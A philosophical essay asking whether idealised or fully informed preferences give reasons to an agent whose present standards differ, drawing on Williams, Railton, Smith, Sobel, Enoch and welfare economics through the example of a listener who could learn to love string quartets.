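# Whether idealised preferences give reasons to an agent who does not yet hold the standards behind them

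## What idealised preferences are and why changed standards make trouble

An idealised preference is what a person would prefer if they were fully informed about the options, vividly aware of what each would be like, and reasoning soundly. Philosophers use such preferences to explain what is good for a person and what a person has reason to do. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds the idea in Henry Sidgwick, who thought a desire-based account of a person's good would be better if it considered what the person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. Sidgwick ultimately did not accept the account, but John Rawls took up a version of it in 1971, and many moral philosophers and economists have followed. The idea also underlies Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, that a powerful AI act on what humanity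 would want if people knew more.

Becoming informed may change what a person cares about as well as what they believe. If it does, anyone who appeals to idealised preferences has to explain why the resulting preferences should matter to the person who has not changed.

Most philosophers who idealise preferences are subjectivists. They think a person's attitudes make things good for that person, or give that person reasons, rather than merely detecting a goodness that was already there. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says that for subjectivists the right sort of desire grounds a thing's goodness for someone and does not just track it. Objective theories hold that at least some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whatever their attitudes. The exact border between the two is disputed. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction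 in Well-being*, draw it by the role a theory gives to "warrantless attitudes" in grounding well-being. These are, roughly, attitudes that count whether or not their objects merit them.

### From actual to idealised preferences

The simplest form of subjectivism bases people's reasons on whatever they now want. Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and External Reasons*, gave the standard example of why that fails. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. He therefore wants to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to do so.

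Williams concluded that the man only thinks he has a reason to drink the petrol. This is the natural thing to say, and it would be very odd to say that he has one. Williams still felt some pull the other way, because if the man drinks, his desire and belief explain the act in the same way as they would if the bottle held gin. On Williams's rule, a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to believe that the act would serve it. The petrol case fits either clause. The man's desire to drink what is in this bottle exists only because he mistakes it for gin. His desire for gin does not depend on that mistake, but drinking from the bottle will not satisfy it.

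Ignorance can also keep someone from wanting what would benefit her. Sobel imagines someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any, but who would love it after one bite. In another of his cases, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her miserable. In all these cases, what the person would want if she knew the facts looks like a better guide than what she actually wants.

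Some subjectivists think we don't need to appeal to hypothetical desires. Heathwood considers someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie but has unknowingly developed a severe cherry allergy. He argues that we don't need an informed desire, as is usually thought, to explain why this person should leave the pie alone. Eating it may well be good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because it will frustrate so many of his other actual desires, such as not to be sick and to go on a hike. *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* (Reitsma, 2026) also argues for a simpler subjectivism. As Jurjako reports the argument in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), the drinker's basic desire is for a gin and tonic, and the facts about what would satisfy that desire settle what he should do. Jurjako replies that calling an action advisable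 already brings in a better-informed adviser.

Reitsma seems to be right about the petrol case. Sobel grants that the only issue there is a mistake about the means to a fixed end. So the case supports a modest kind of idealisation, which gives people true beliefs about how to get what they want but doesn't revise what they want. Theories that appeal to a fully informed self usually allow that revision too, and they need some other case to support it.

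### A case in which the standards change

A woman has heard a fair amount of classical music and is indifferent to it, but she would come to love it if she spent years learning to listen, and perhaps to play. Callard (2016) gives this example in *Proleptic Reasons* and describes learning to appreciate such music as a foray into a new domain of value.

A person's *standards* are the dispositions by which she judges options better or worse: her basic desires, tastes and ideals, and her ways of weighing them. The worth of option o by standards s is written u_s(o). If gin is worth 10 and petrol −1,000 by the drinker's standards, and he thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the bottle holds petrol, then drinking looks to be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or 8.99. When he learns that it does hold petrol, the same calculation gives −1,000, because the probabilities have changed while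 his standards, and so the values of 10 and −1,000, have stayed the same.

Let o be an evening of string quartets. By the listener's present standards s, the evening is worth 1 and an evening at home is worth 3. By the standards t that she would have after training, the quartets are worth 9 and the evening at home is still worth 3. The two sets of standards use different scales, so only the order within each set is meaningful. She need not be making any mistake. She knows how long quartets last, how they sound to her, and that people who train their ears often come to love them, and u_s(o) = 1 is correct by her present standards. If becoming informed turns s into t, her idealised preference is based on u_t(o). Does that preference give a reason to an agent who holds s?

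Pineapple is probably closer to petrol than to the music. Someone who would love it at the first bite presumably has the right palate already and just hasn't tasted it. Its worth by her present standards was high all along, and she underestimated it. Caviar is a better match for the music. Heathwood quotes James Griffin, who did not like caviar and thought that anyone who served him some today would be doing him no kindness, except as a step in educating his palate. Griffin's remark also shows that "the option" can mean two things: hearing a quartet tonight with untrained ears, or taking ten years of lessons and then hearing quartets. A preference for the second does not imply a preference for the first.

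Musical training partly corrects a person's picture of the music, since it teaches her to hear things she used to miss, such as the return of a theme or an inner voice. That is a reason to doubt that the music case is different in kind. But a person could learn to follow every line of a fugue and still be bored by it, so if the trained listener is not bored, something besides her hearing has changed.

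George Stigler and Gary Becker raised a more general objection in 1977. They argued that apparent changes of taste are changes in information or circumstance, and that underlying preferences are fixed and universal. On their account, people who follow fashion want social distinction throughout, and only what confers it changes. One could likewise say that the listener has always wanted enjoyment and that training makes her better at getting it from quartets. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) reply in *Preference Change* that one can nearly always build such a model, but only by adding assumptions that may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Whether the economists' description fits the listener depends largely on what she cares about now. If all she wants from an evening is enjoyment, of whatever sort, it fits, and training is only a better means to something she already wants.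 It doesn't fit if she has no such general aim, or if she would acquire a love of the music and not just a new source of pleasant evenings.

A theory also can't keep standards fixed by allowing only information and leaving training out. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences, which rest on other preferences together with beliefs, from fundamental ones, which rest on no other preferences. Someone who learns that the lottery ticket in a friend's left hand is the winner will prefer it to the one in the right, but only a derived preference has changed. They also describe an outgoing person who reads a letter announcing the death of someone she loved and loses her taste for company. The news changes her fundamental preferences without giving her any premise from which the change follows. Information can have a similar effect in the petrol case. In an example of Reitsma's that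 Jurjako discusses, the drinker starts to consider that waiters may be dishonest, becomes frightened, and loses all desire to drink in bars. He is better informed, but it is far from obvious that his new aversion shows what he had reason to do before.

### What it would be for a preference to guide

Whether u_t(o) can guide the listener depends on what "guide" means. An idealised preference might make it the case that she has a reason, be evidence that she has one, or be something she can use in her own deliberation. The same preference can meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

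Subjectivists who idealise claim that idealised preferences make it the case that an agent has reasons, rather than merely indicating reasons the agent already has. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, makes the corresponding distinction for welfare. On constitutive theories, satisfying a person's preferences constitutes their welfare. On the evidential view, which he takes from Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, people's preferences indicate what is good for them so long as they seek their own benefit and judge it well. Fumagalli defends the constitutive claim, but only for preferences that rest on accurate information and are reasonably consistent. He calls the more ambitious version, which appeals to what people would want with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, untenable. His more modest version leaves less room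 for standards to change, though the letter shows that they still can.

If the trained listener's preference is evidence, it must be evidence of something. An objectivist can say it is evidence that the quartets are good, which a trained ear detects better than an untrained one, but a subjectivist cannot say that. The philosopher David Enoch built an objection on this point in 2005, as Sobel reports. People clean a watch and charge its battery because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, there would be nothing to improve. Enoch argued that a theorist who wants to improve people's preferences before consulting them therefore seems to be treating those preferences as a gauge of some independent value while denying that there is any.

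Sobel answers that what the option would be like is an independent fact, which the agent can get right or wrong. A desire based on a false picture is for the option as imagined, and only an informed desire is for the option itself. He compares informing a desire to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clear her palate between flavours and vary the order, without any prior view about which flavour she ought to prefer.

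That is a good reply when standards stay fixed. The ice cream test works because the taster judges every flavour by the same standards. In the music case the listener's standards change, and she already has an accurate picture of how quartets sound to her. Accuracy about the option does not settle whether to judge it by s or t. The importance of this is easy to miss because standards don't change in most everyday examples. Suppose a drug would make her adore the hum of a refrigerator. On the drug, her u_t(o) would also be high, but few people would take that as a reason to sit by the refrigerator, or to take the drug. A subjectivist who wants the music to count and the hum not to must find some difference between them other than how much the later self would enjoy each.

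The demand that an agent be able to use an idealised preference in deliberation is separate from the demand that it make something a reason for her. Williams held that when others correctly say a man has a reason, in the sense Williams cared about, they say something he could come to say of himself by deliberating. The listener can reason from the fact that she would love quartets if she trained, since she can learn it from friends who did. She cannot yet reason from whatever her trained self would point to in the music. A preference might therefore make something a reason for her even if she could not use it in deliberation. It might also serve as evidence, as a doctor's advice does, without making anything a reason.

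### Well-being and reasons for action

So far we have treated "good for her" and "a reason for her" together, as many writers do. Sobel expects his defence of idealised well-being to carry over to reasons. Heathwood notes the argument that if people have reason only to satisfy their desires, and always have some reason to do what is in their interests, then their interests must also lie in satisfying their desires.

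Claims about a person's well-being are still different from claims about her reasons. A father who gives up his evenings to nurse a neighbour may have excellent reason to do so even if his own life goes no better for it. Sobel accordingly treats a person's well-being as one important source of reasons among others. A person may also lack a reason to pursue something that would benefit her. Williams allowed that someone might need a thing but have no reason, in his sense, to pursue it, because deliberation could not connect it with any of her motives. One could likewise hold that a life with music would be better for the listener but that she has no reason to begin the lessons, so an argument about what would enrich her life does not by itself settle what she should do this year.

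Four answers to the listener's question have serious defenders. The first is that her fully informed self has authority over her and its wants give her reasons, at least when it is asked what it wants for her as she actually is (the advice model). The second, internalism about reasons, is that she has only the reasons she could reach by sound deliberation from her present motivations. The third, Callard's, is that she can have a reason to acquire standards she lacks, and that this reason is not of the internalist's kind. The fourth is that no idealised self has authority over her until she chooses which one to trust.

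## The view that the fully informed self has authority

People often defer to better-informed versions of themselves. Someone unsure about a job offer visits the office and talks to the people who work there before answering, because she trusts what she will want next week more than what she wants today. Philosophers who give the fully informed self authority extend this idea to claim that a person's good, and perhaps her reasons too, depends on what she would want if she had nothing left to find out.

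Sobel traces the view to John Stuart Mill. Jeremy Bentham had identified a person's good with pleasure, and Mill replaced this with a test by competent judges. On his test, when someone is fully acquainted with two things, the one she prefers for its own sake, leaving morality aside, does more for her well-being. Sidgwick applied the idea to a whole life. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (Robertson 2003) quotes his statement that a man's future good is what he would "now desire and seek on the whole" if he accurately foresaw, and could fully imagine, where every course open to him led.

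Mill's test seems to favour the trained self of the woman who could learn to love string quartets. That self has heard quartets both before and after training, while her present self knows only what they are like before it. This is probably the best argument for giving acquired standards authority. Sidgwick's word "now" favours her present self instead, since it suggests a person who stays as she is but knows more about what lies ahead.

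### Railton's definition

Peter Railton gave the view its standard modern form in two articles of 1986. In "Facts and Values", which Robertson quotes, Railton writes that a person's good "consists in what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, made no mistakes in his thinking, and always chose suitable means to his ends.

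Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, reaches the same idea by starting from hindsight. My wanting something does little to recommend it if, had I known it better, I would wish I had never sought it. Railton then imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with all the facts about his body, mind, history and surroundings. He calls the result A+. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

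His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of certain facts about him, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to have them. These facts, which Railton calls the reduction basis, include Lonnie's dehydration, how various liquids would affect him, his existing tastes and "his ability to acquire certain new tastes". Railton compares the case to radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist might give a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth, but the physics makes that the probability, not the physicist's opinion. So Railton's advisor has the authority of someone who can detect facts about you that you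 can't. The theory is still subjectivist in spirit, because the facts that count concern what would engage this particular person.

Railton thinks Lonnie should care what Lonnie-Plus would want because people who wonder whether something they want is good for them usually suspect that they know too little or are not thinking straight. Learning that their fully informed selves would still want them to want it would ease this worry, and learning the opposite would deepen it. He grants that this response may be "merely psychological" and not required by logic or reason. Most people probably do respond this way when the informed self knows more about dehydration. It is less clear that they would if the informed self had come to care about different things, and Connie Rosati and others have argued that such a self may be too alien to speak for the actual person.

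### The conditional fallacy and the move to advice

Railton's question, what A+ would want A to want, avoids a fatal mistake in the simpler example model. On that model, a person has reason to do exactly what she would be motivated to do if she were fully informed and rational. Suppose someone wants to see a film tonight and doesn't know when it starts. She plainly has a reason to look up the time. But if she were fully informed, she would already know it and have no wish to look, so the example model wrongly implies that she has no reason to.

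Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. A theorist commits it by analysing a fact about someone in terms of what would happen under a certain condition, and overlooking that the condition would change the fact. Robert Shope identified it in many areas of philosophy in 1978, and Robertson explains it with a case like the film, about a trip to the library. The film-goer has her reason because she is ignorant, and the theorist's condition removes her ignorance. Sobel calls reasons "fragile" when the actual person has them and her informed self does not. In his example, everyone is glad to have tasted a certain food once and nobody wants it again. Someone who has never eaten it has a reason to try it, but her informed self already knows the taste and so has no such reason.

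The example model can also supply reasons that a person would do badly to act on. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) retells a case that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player is so angry that she wants to hit the winner with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if the actual player walks over, she will not be able to stop herself from hitting the winner.

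On the advice model, the player should do what her rational self would want her actual self to do, given how angry she is, which is to leave the court and calm down. The model also gives the right result in the film case. The film-goer's informed self has no need to look up the times but wants her actual self to do so, because otherwise she may miss the film.

Smith built this model into a theory of reasons in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and still defends it in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). He now illustrates it with a man who cares only about having as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would give this man more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, so his ideal counterpart would simply eat the apple. But the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he could resist it only by causing himself pain. Whether he has most reason to eat the apple therefore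 depends on how much resisting would hurt. An advisor can take that pain into account, whereas an exemplar's own choice would not reflect it, because he feels no temptation.

It is harder to say how much of a person's ignorance the advisor should leave in place. Frank Jackson, in a comment published alongside Smith's article, raises this problem with the example of a doctor who has three drugs, A, B and C. One of A and C would cure her patient completely and the other would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. Drug B would very probably cure him partially. In fact A is the cure, so a fully informed self would want her to give A, but Jackson thinks she ought to give B. If a complete cure is worth 10, a partial cure 8 and death −1,000, a coin-toss between A and C has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −495, and B is worth about 8. Smith can reply that his theory concerns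 objective reasons, which depend on the facts, and that one can work out what is sensible for someone who doesn't know those facts by weighting the same values by the probabilities she assigns to the outcomes. That reply seems adequate, but it means that even perfect advice doesn't always settle what a person should do with the information she has.

### Whether advice keeps its link with motivation

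Internalists hold that a reason must be able to move the person who has it. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, objects that Smith's model loses this connection. The squash player's advisor wants the player to leave the court, but that desire is about what someone else in a different state should do. It can't make the advisor leave, because the advisor isn't on the court, and it doesn't move the player, who wants to hit someone. Johnson argues that if Smith ties the advice back to what the rational self would be motivated to do, his view collapses into the example model. Johnson also thinks the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms of it.

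One response is to give up the connection between reasons and motivation. In 2001 Sobel argued that the best subjectivist theories use an ideal advisor, and that such theories allow for fragile reasons, which full information would destroy. Sobel concluded that Williams's internalism must be false. Robertson replies that fragile reasons don't refute Williams, because they can still motivate someone who is only partly informed. The film-goer can know that she doesn't know the starting time, and this can move her to look it up.

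Robertson finds a harder case for Williams. Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. One pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma seems to have a reason to take the pill, yet no version of her who deliberated soundly would be motivated to take it. A soundly deliberating advisor would dread the pill for herself but want Emma to take it. The advice model therefore gives the right answer, because the advisor need not share Emma's motives, which is the feature Johnson objects to.

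Tubert tries to keep a role for both advice and motivation in her account of reasons. She distinguishes motivated desires, which depend on other desires through reasoning, from unmotivated ones, which don't. Wanting to take the number 5 bus because it goes to the beach is motivated, and waking up with a longing for the beach is not. On her account, a person has a reason to do something in her circumstances just when a version of her who deliberates soundly would advise it. Those circumstances include her unmotivated desires and what she is capable of doing, so the advisor may revise the desire to take the bus but must leave the longing as it is. As for motivation, Tubert requires only that it be possible for the person to do the thing in those circumstances, moved by the consideration in question. Someone who wants to get to the beach quickly meets this condition even if she doesn't know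 about the bus.

Moving from example to advice is a good answer to Johnson, but it changes which option the idealised self assesses and doesn't by itself change the standards she uses. On the example model, the trained listener says how much she wants quartets for herself. On the advice model, she considers quartets for someone with untrained ears, and she will probably not recommend an evening of them tonight, though she may well recommend ten years of lessons. If she judges the lessons by her acquired standards t, the untrained listener can still ask why t should count. If Tubert is right that the advisor must hold unmotivated desires fixed, and a love of music would be a new unmotivated desire, then the advisor has to work from the desires behind the present standards s. This answers Johnson's complaint, but the trained self loses any special authority. It seems that a defender of the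 advice model can either keep the link with present motivation or give weight to acquired standards, but will struggle to do both.

Kate Manne holds that someone has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal conversation with a wise, well-informed and kindly advisor. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, objects with the case of Mrs Prideful, who would become so depressed on meeting anyone much more rational than she is that she would lose all her ordinary desires. She is hungry and obviously has a reason to eat a snack, but she would not want one after talking with an ideal advisor. Similarly, Ms Introvert is lonely and has every reason to call an old friend, but the talk would leave her too exhausted to want more company.

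Manne had anticipated part of this problem. A man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin has a reason to find out what is in it, but once his advisor has told him, he has nothing left to find out. Manne suggested considering a shorter conversation, in which the advisor says only that the drink is not what he thinks and that he should check. Hyun accepts that this solves the petrol case, but it doesn't help with Mrs Prideful, who despairs as soon as the conversation starts.

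Railton's and Smith's advisors need never meet the people they advise, so Mrs Prideful's advisor can simply want her to have the snack. But something similar could happen within the advisor. Becoming fully informed might leave a person frightened or indifferent, and her wishes for her actual self might then reflect the shock. In a footnote, Railton warns that the information needed to discover a person's interests may "perturb his psychology" and so alter what is being studied, just as asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. He calls for a "perturbation theory" to correct for this. Such a theory would have to separate changes that reveal what was already good for the person from changes that replace it with something new, which is the question the listener faces.

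### Why improve desires that are supposed to create value?

"Why Idealize?" (Enoch 2005) raises a more fundamental challenge than any of these cases. If a watch's reading determined the time, nobody would clean the watch to make it more accurate. Enoch thinks subjectivists face a similar problem. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but doing so often leads to the wrong answers. Relying on idealised desires leads to better answers, but the only good reasons for idealising assume that it helps us detect value that exists independently of our desires.

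Sobel reports that Enoch considers four rationales for idealising. The natural one treats idealising as a way to make an instrument more reliable, but the watch example shows why a subjectivist can't use it. Another is that idealised theories match our judgements about what is good for people. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but many theories could fit the same judgements, so a theorist needs a further reason to prefer an idealised one.

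The rationale he takes from David Lewis is that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them ordinarily try to imagine it more fully, and trust the desires that result. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that values are independent of them and that vivid imagination helps to detect them. The last rationale accepts this account of ordinary thought but replaces the ordinary notion of value with a revised one that keeps most of what people need from it. Enoch admits that his argument does not count against such a revision. This concession is larger than it looks, because Sobel counts Railton, Lewis, Williams and Richard Brandt, another leading defender of informed desires, among those who offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

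Sobel also doubts that anyone idealises preferences to reach answers chosen beforehand. Critics often complain that no one could know what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging a theory would be unlikely to pick a method whose results are so hard to predict. His own rationale is that an accurate idea of what an option would be like lets a person want the option itself and not a false picture of it. This explains why someone who has never tasted pineapple should give weight to what she would want after a bite, without assuming that pineapple has any value apart from her liking it.

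Enoch also has an argument about alienation. Subjectivists want a person's good to connect with that very person, and he thinks only her actual desires can secure this. Sobel points out that visitors to a town happily ask the residents which restaurants are good. It would be strange for a visitor to refuse their advice because she did not yet have the desires she would form after hearing it. Her actual desires may also include some she wishes she didn't have. Sobel seems to have the better argument, at least about restaurants. But the residents can help because their tastes are likely to resemble the visitor's, and she might reasonably hesitate if they offered to give her new tastes.

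Enoch rejected the defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks both sides have missed something. He argues that subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose, because idealisation can play very different roles in such a theory.

Railton's comparison with radioactive decay suggests a further reply to Enoch. If facts about Lonnie make clear fluids good for him, then Lonnie-Plus is a kind of instrument for detecting what is good for him, and it makes sense to improve an instrument. But Enoch could ask why those facts about Lonnie matter rather than others. The obvious answer is that an informed Lonnie would base his wishes on them, which brings back the question of why informed wishes should count.

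### How far an accurate forecast reaches

Sobel's reply clearly covers an untried taste, and it might seem to cover the music as well. The listener knows how quartets sound to her now, but not what hearing them would be like after ten years of lessons. Sobel's forecast has to include what living through an option would be like, so a full forecast of the trained life would have to convey the pleasure of hearing the parts fit together. She lacks that information now, and having it might make her want the lessons.

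But it might do so in two ways. She might learn how absorbing trained listening is and judge, by her present standards, that such a life is better than the one she has. Her idealised preference would then rest on u_s, and the forecast would work as it does with pineapple. Or the forecast might give her the new love itself, so that she now prefers the trained life by t. Sobel counts a desire as truly for its object if accurate information would sustain *or create* it, which includes both cases. His rationale supports only the first, because knowing exactly what it is like to love something is different from loving it. A person could perfectly forecast the bliss of a drug that makes people adore the hum of a refrigerator and still not want to take it.

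The hum is also a problem for Mill's test. Someone on the drug has heard refrigerators both before and after taking it, just as the trained listener has heard quartets both before and after training. If acquaintance with both sides were enough for authority, both people would have it. A defender can reply that the drug damages judgement and musical training doesn't. That is surely true in some sense, but it is a claim about which ways of acquiring standards are good, and Mill's test doesn't supply it.

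Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a related complaint using the case of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that Railton has no good answer to whether David's idealised self would want him to want to go. If outsiders can't know, the analysis threatens to become circular, because David's good rests on desires that nobody has explained. If they can work it out from David's present desires, his good is not independent of his mind. If they work it out from the fact that an idealised David would be a music fan, that fact gives no reason to an actual David who may have no feeling for music.

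Railton can answer most of this. Outsiders' ignorance of what David would want doesn't make the definition circular. Railton claimed only that David's good was independent of his opinions, not of his motives. An advisor who knew that David would be bored wouldn't send him to the festival tonight either. But Zhuang's last point is sound if David would first have to become a different sort of listener. The idealised David's love of music doesn't, on its own, give the actual David a reason to go, or to start becoming a fan.

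Railton's best resource here is the ability to acquire new tastes, which he includes in the reduction basis. In a more precise version of his definition, something is good for a person at a time only if the relevant facts about that person exist at that time. The listener's capacity to learn to love quartets exists now, so her trained self could be reporting something already true of her. But she could probably also learn to love golf or gossip and, with the drug, the refrigerator. Each of these capacities is a present fact about her, and together they don't settle which she should develop. Railton accepted that some people might be so made that unappealing things are essential to their flourishing, and that critics could still object to those things on moral or aesthetic grounds. But that concerns people who are already made that way, and it doesn't settle which of the people the listener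 could become should advise her.

### Smith's revision

Smith (1994) held that fully rational people would all converge on the same basic desires. If that were true, it would matter little whose standards the advisor began with or how information changed them. The convergence would have to include every possible being whose desires were beyond reasoned criticism.

Smith now thinks that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each revise their principles and judgements until they fit together, taking the other's arguments into account. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Smith can't say that the ideal reasoner is the one who started from premises that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that anything is desirable. In 1994 he blamed the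 failure to converge on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now accepts that he never showed how to recognise either without assuming the answer.

Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Agents, like parasites, belong to a kind with its own standard. Just as a good parasite is good at living off its host, an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, whatever its circumstances. Conflict between its earlier and later desires can threaten this reliability, and so can interference from other agents. Smith argues that ideal agents must therefore want everyone to have the capacity to gain knowledge and realise their desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of that capacity. So they do converge, but on little more than helping and not interfering. These shared desires give everyone moral reasons. All other reasons depend on whatever basic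 desires a person happens to have, and Smith says he was wrong to insist otherwise.

Smith's argument depends on measuring how ideal an agent is by how reliably it acts on its reasons. It will not persuade someone who thinks that a lucky or powerful egoist could be just as good an agent, and Smith defers the argument that no rival conception does better. But the retreat matters here even if the new argument succeeds, because ideal agents may differ in whether they love quartets. The listener's ideal counterpart has the desires that she would have if hers were suitably general, coherent and unified, and knows everything about the means to satisfy them, but need not have taken music lessons.

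Under one of Smith's conditions, which follows Williams, a person is open to criticism if she doesn't now want something she would want after vividly imagining it. If the thought of it delights her, she should be disposed to bring it about, on pain of incoherence. So if the listener is thrilled when she imagines following a fugue, she already has some reason to start lessons. If she imagines it clearly and feels nothing, Smith's revised theory seems to give her none. His requirement not to interfere with one's own future desires would forbid her to sabotage a music lover she is going to become, but it wouldn't determine whether she should become one.

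### Informed preferences in welfare economics

Economists who advise governments have a practical reason to want some version of this view, because they need to say which policies make people better off and their evidence is mostly people's choices. Fumagalli addresses his defence of informed preferences to these economists. He considers five objections, three of which bear on the authority of an informed self.

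Robert Sugden and his co-authors argue that economists who correct people's choices imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person, and that psychology does not support this idea. If the preferences are merely hypothetical, they may belong to somebody else. Fumagalli cites Tyler Cowen's remark that a self with a radically different brain "cannot judge my welfare". Fumagalli replies that economists need no inner agent. They can state conditions, such as having accurate information about the available options and not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and then ask which preferences meet them. Satisfying such preferences tends to serve people's own goals better, and people with circular preferences can trade their way to a certain loss.

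Sugden also calls the hope of reconstructing people's informed preferences a "mirage". Fumagalli answers that economists can often work from the consistent core of someone's choices, and that experiments show people revising circular choices once they notice them. Economists can also test whether people understood a question, or track their eyes to see which options they looked at. When a question's framing changes people's answers, economists can sometimes still put upper and lower bounds on what a person would pay. Fumagalli's answer is persuasive for choices about savings or insurance.

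Fumagalli does less well against Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, who deny that preferring something ever makes it better for a person, however informed the preference. He replies that in many cases nobody disputes that satisfying informed preferences makes people better off, and that the disputed cases are hard for every theory of welfare. But someone who thinks that preferences are only evidence of welfare can agree about all the undisputed cases. Fumagalli objects to this evidential view mostly on the grounds that its conditions rarely hold and are hard for economists to check. These objections may give economists a reason to work with his theory, but they don't show that preferences create welfare.

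Fumagalli's modest conditions mostly avoid the problem of changed standards because they ask for so little change, but they do not solve it when it arises. One of the methods he defends, from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, counts one option as clearly better than another only if people never choose the other when the first is available. The listener chooses an evening at home before training and the quartets afterwards. If economists treat training as an incidental feature of the setting, like the order of dishes on a menu, the method ranks neither option above the other. They could set her earlier choices aside as mistakes, but Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if it rests on a picture of the options that conflicts with the information available to the chooser. The listener accurately pictured what an evening of quartets would be like for her untrained ear, so her earlier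 choices do not count as mistakes.

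## The view that reasons reach only as far as present standards

The listener who prefers an evening at home knows how quartets sound to her and is making no mistake, so perhaps she has no reason to take up music. Bernard Williams's internalism implies that she has none unless she could reason her way to taking it up from something she already cares about. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, gives the wording that Williams came to prefer: a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from her "subjective motivational set" to her doing it. This is only a necessary condition, so it can show that someone lacks a reason without implying that every motive gives her one.

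### How far deliberation can take someone

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams puts much more into the motivational set than desires in the everyday sense. The set also includes dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects that embody a person's commitments, none of which has to be selfish. All of a person's standards belong to it.

Williams takes an equally broad view of deliberation. It includes working out the most convenient or pleasant way to get something, finding an order in which to satisfy several desires, and deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more. It also includes deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, when that is what a person wants. If the listener were bored enough at home, this last kind of deliberation could conceivably lead her to go to a concert.

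Imagination counts too. Someone who is keen on a plan may lose the desire for it after picturing it more concretely, and picturing something can also create a new desire. Smith follows Williams here in his condition about vivid imagining, so the two agree about a listener who is thrilled by the thought of playing.

Williams is more cautious about unknown facts. Someone can have a reason without knowing the fact that gives it to her, but he thinks the fact's relevance to her actions has to be "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise, people say only that she would have a reason if she knew. The contents of the drinker's bottle meet this condition, but how a fugue would sound to the listener after ten years of training probably doesn't.

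Williams uses a Henry James story as his example of what lies beyond deliberation. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. If his family knew all this and still said that there is a reason for him to join, they would be claiming that he has what Williams calls an external reason.

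Williams thinks such claims are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. A reason must be something a person could act on, and if he did, it would help explain his action. The truth of the family's claim couldn't by itself explain anything Owen did, because the claim is supposed to be true even while he is completely unmoved. His coming to believe it might explain what he did, but once Owen believes that family honour is a reason to enlist, he has a disposition to act on it, and so he has an internal reason.

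The argument therefore depends on how Owen comes to believe that he has a reason to join the army. His relatives might persuade him with a moving speech, but someone who thinks he had the reason all along needs him to acquire the motive by thinking about the matter correctly. Williams replies that Owen has no existing motive from which he could reason his way to joining. If sound deliberation did lead him there from a motive he already had, he would have had an internal reason from the start.

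Like the moving speech, a conversion gives a person new standards that she didn't infer from her old ones. On Williams's view, she may have new reasons afterwards, but the change doesn't show that she had them before. The same is true of someone who takes the drug that makes people adore the hum of a refrigerator.

Williams places rational thought, inspiration and conversion on a continuum with "no fixed boundaries", and he thinks a good theory of practical reasoning should preserve this unclarity. So he can't give a definite verdict on every case like the listener's. A love of quartets that came to her while she was vividly imagining them might count as the result of deliberation, but one that developed gradually, in her sixth year of scales and exercises, would be hard to describe as the result of any kind of reasoning. Musical training seems to work mostly in the second way.

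Williams also had an account of why people keep telling people who are unmoved that they have reasons. Queloz explains that making such a claim can help make it true, an idea Miranda Fricker has developed. Someone who wants the speaker's respect may acquire the missing motive on hearing what the speaker expects. A violin teacher might get the listener to practise this way. But the teacher would be relying on the listener's existing wish for respect, and on Williams's account the claim was not true when the teacher first made it.

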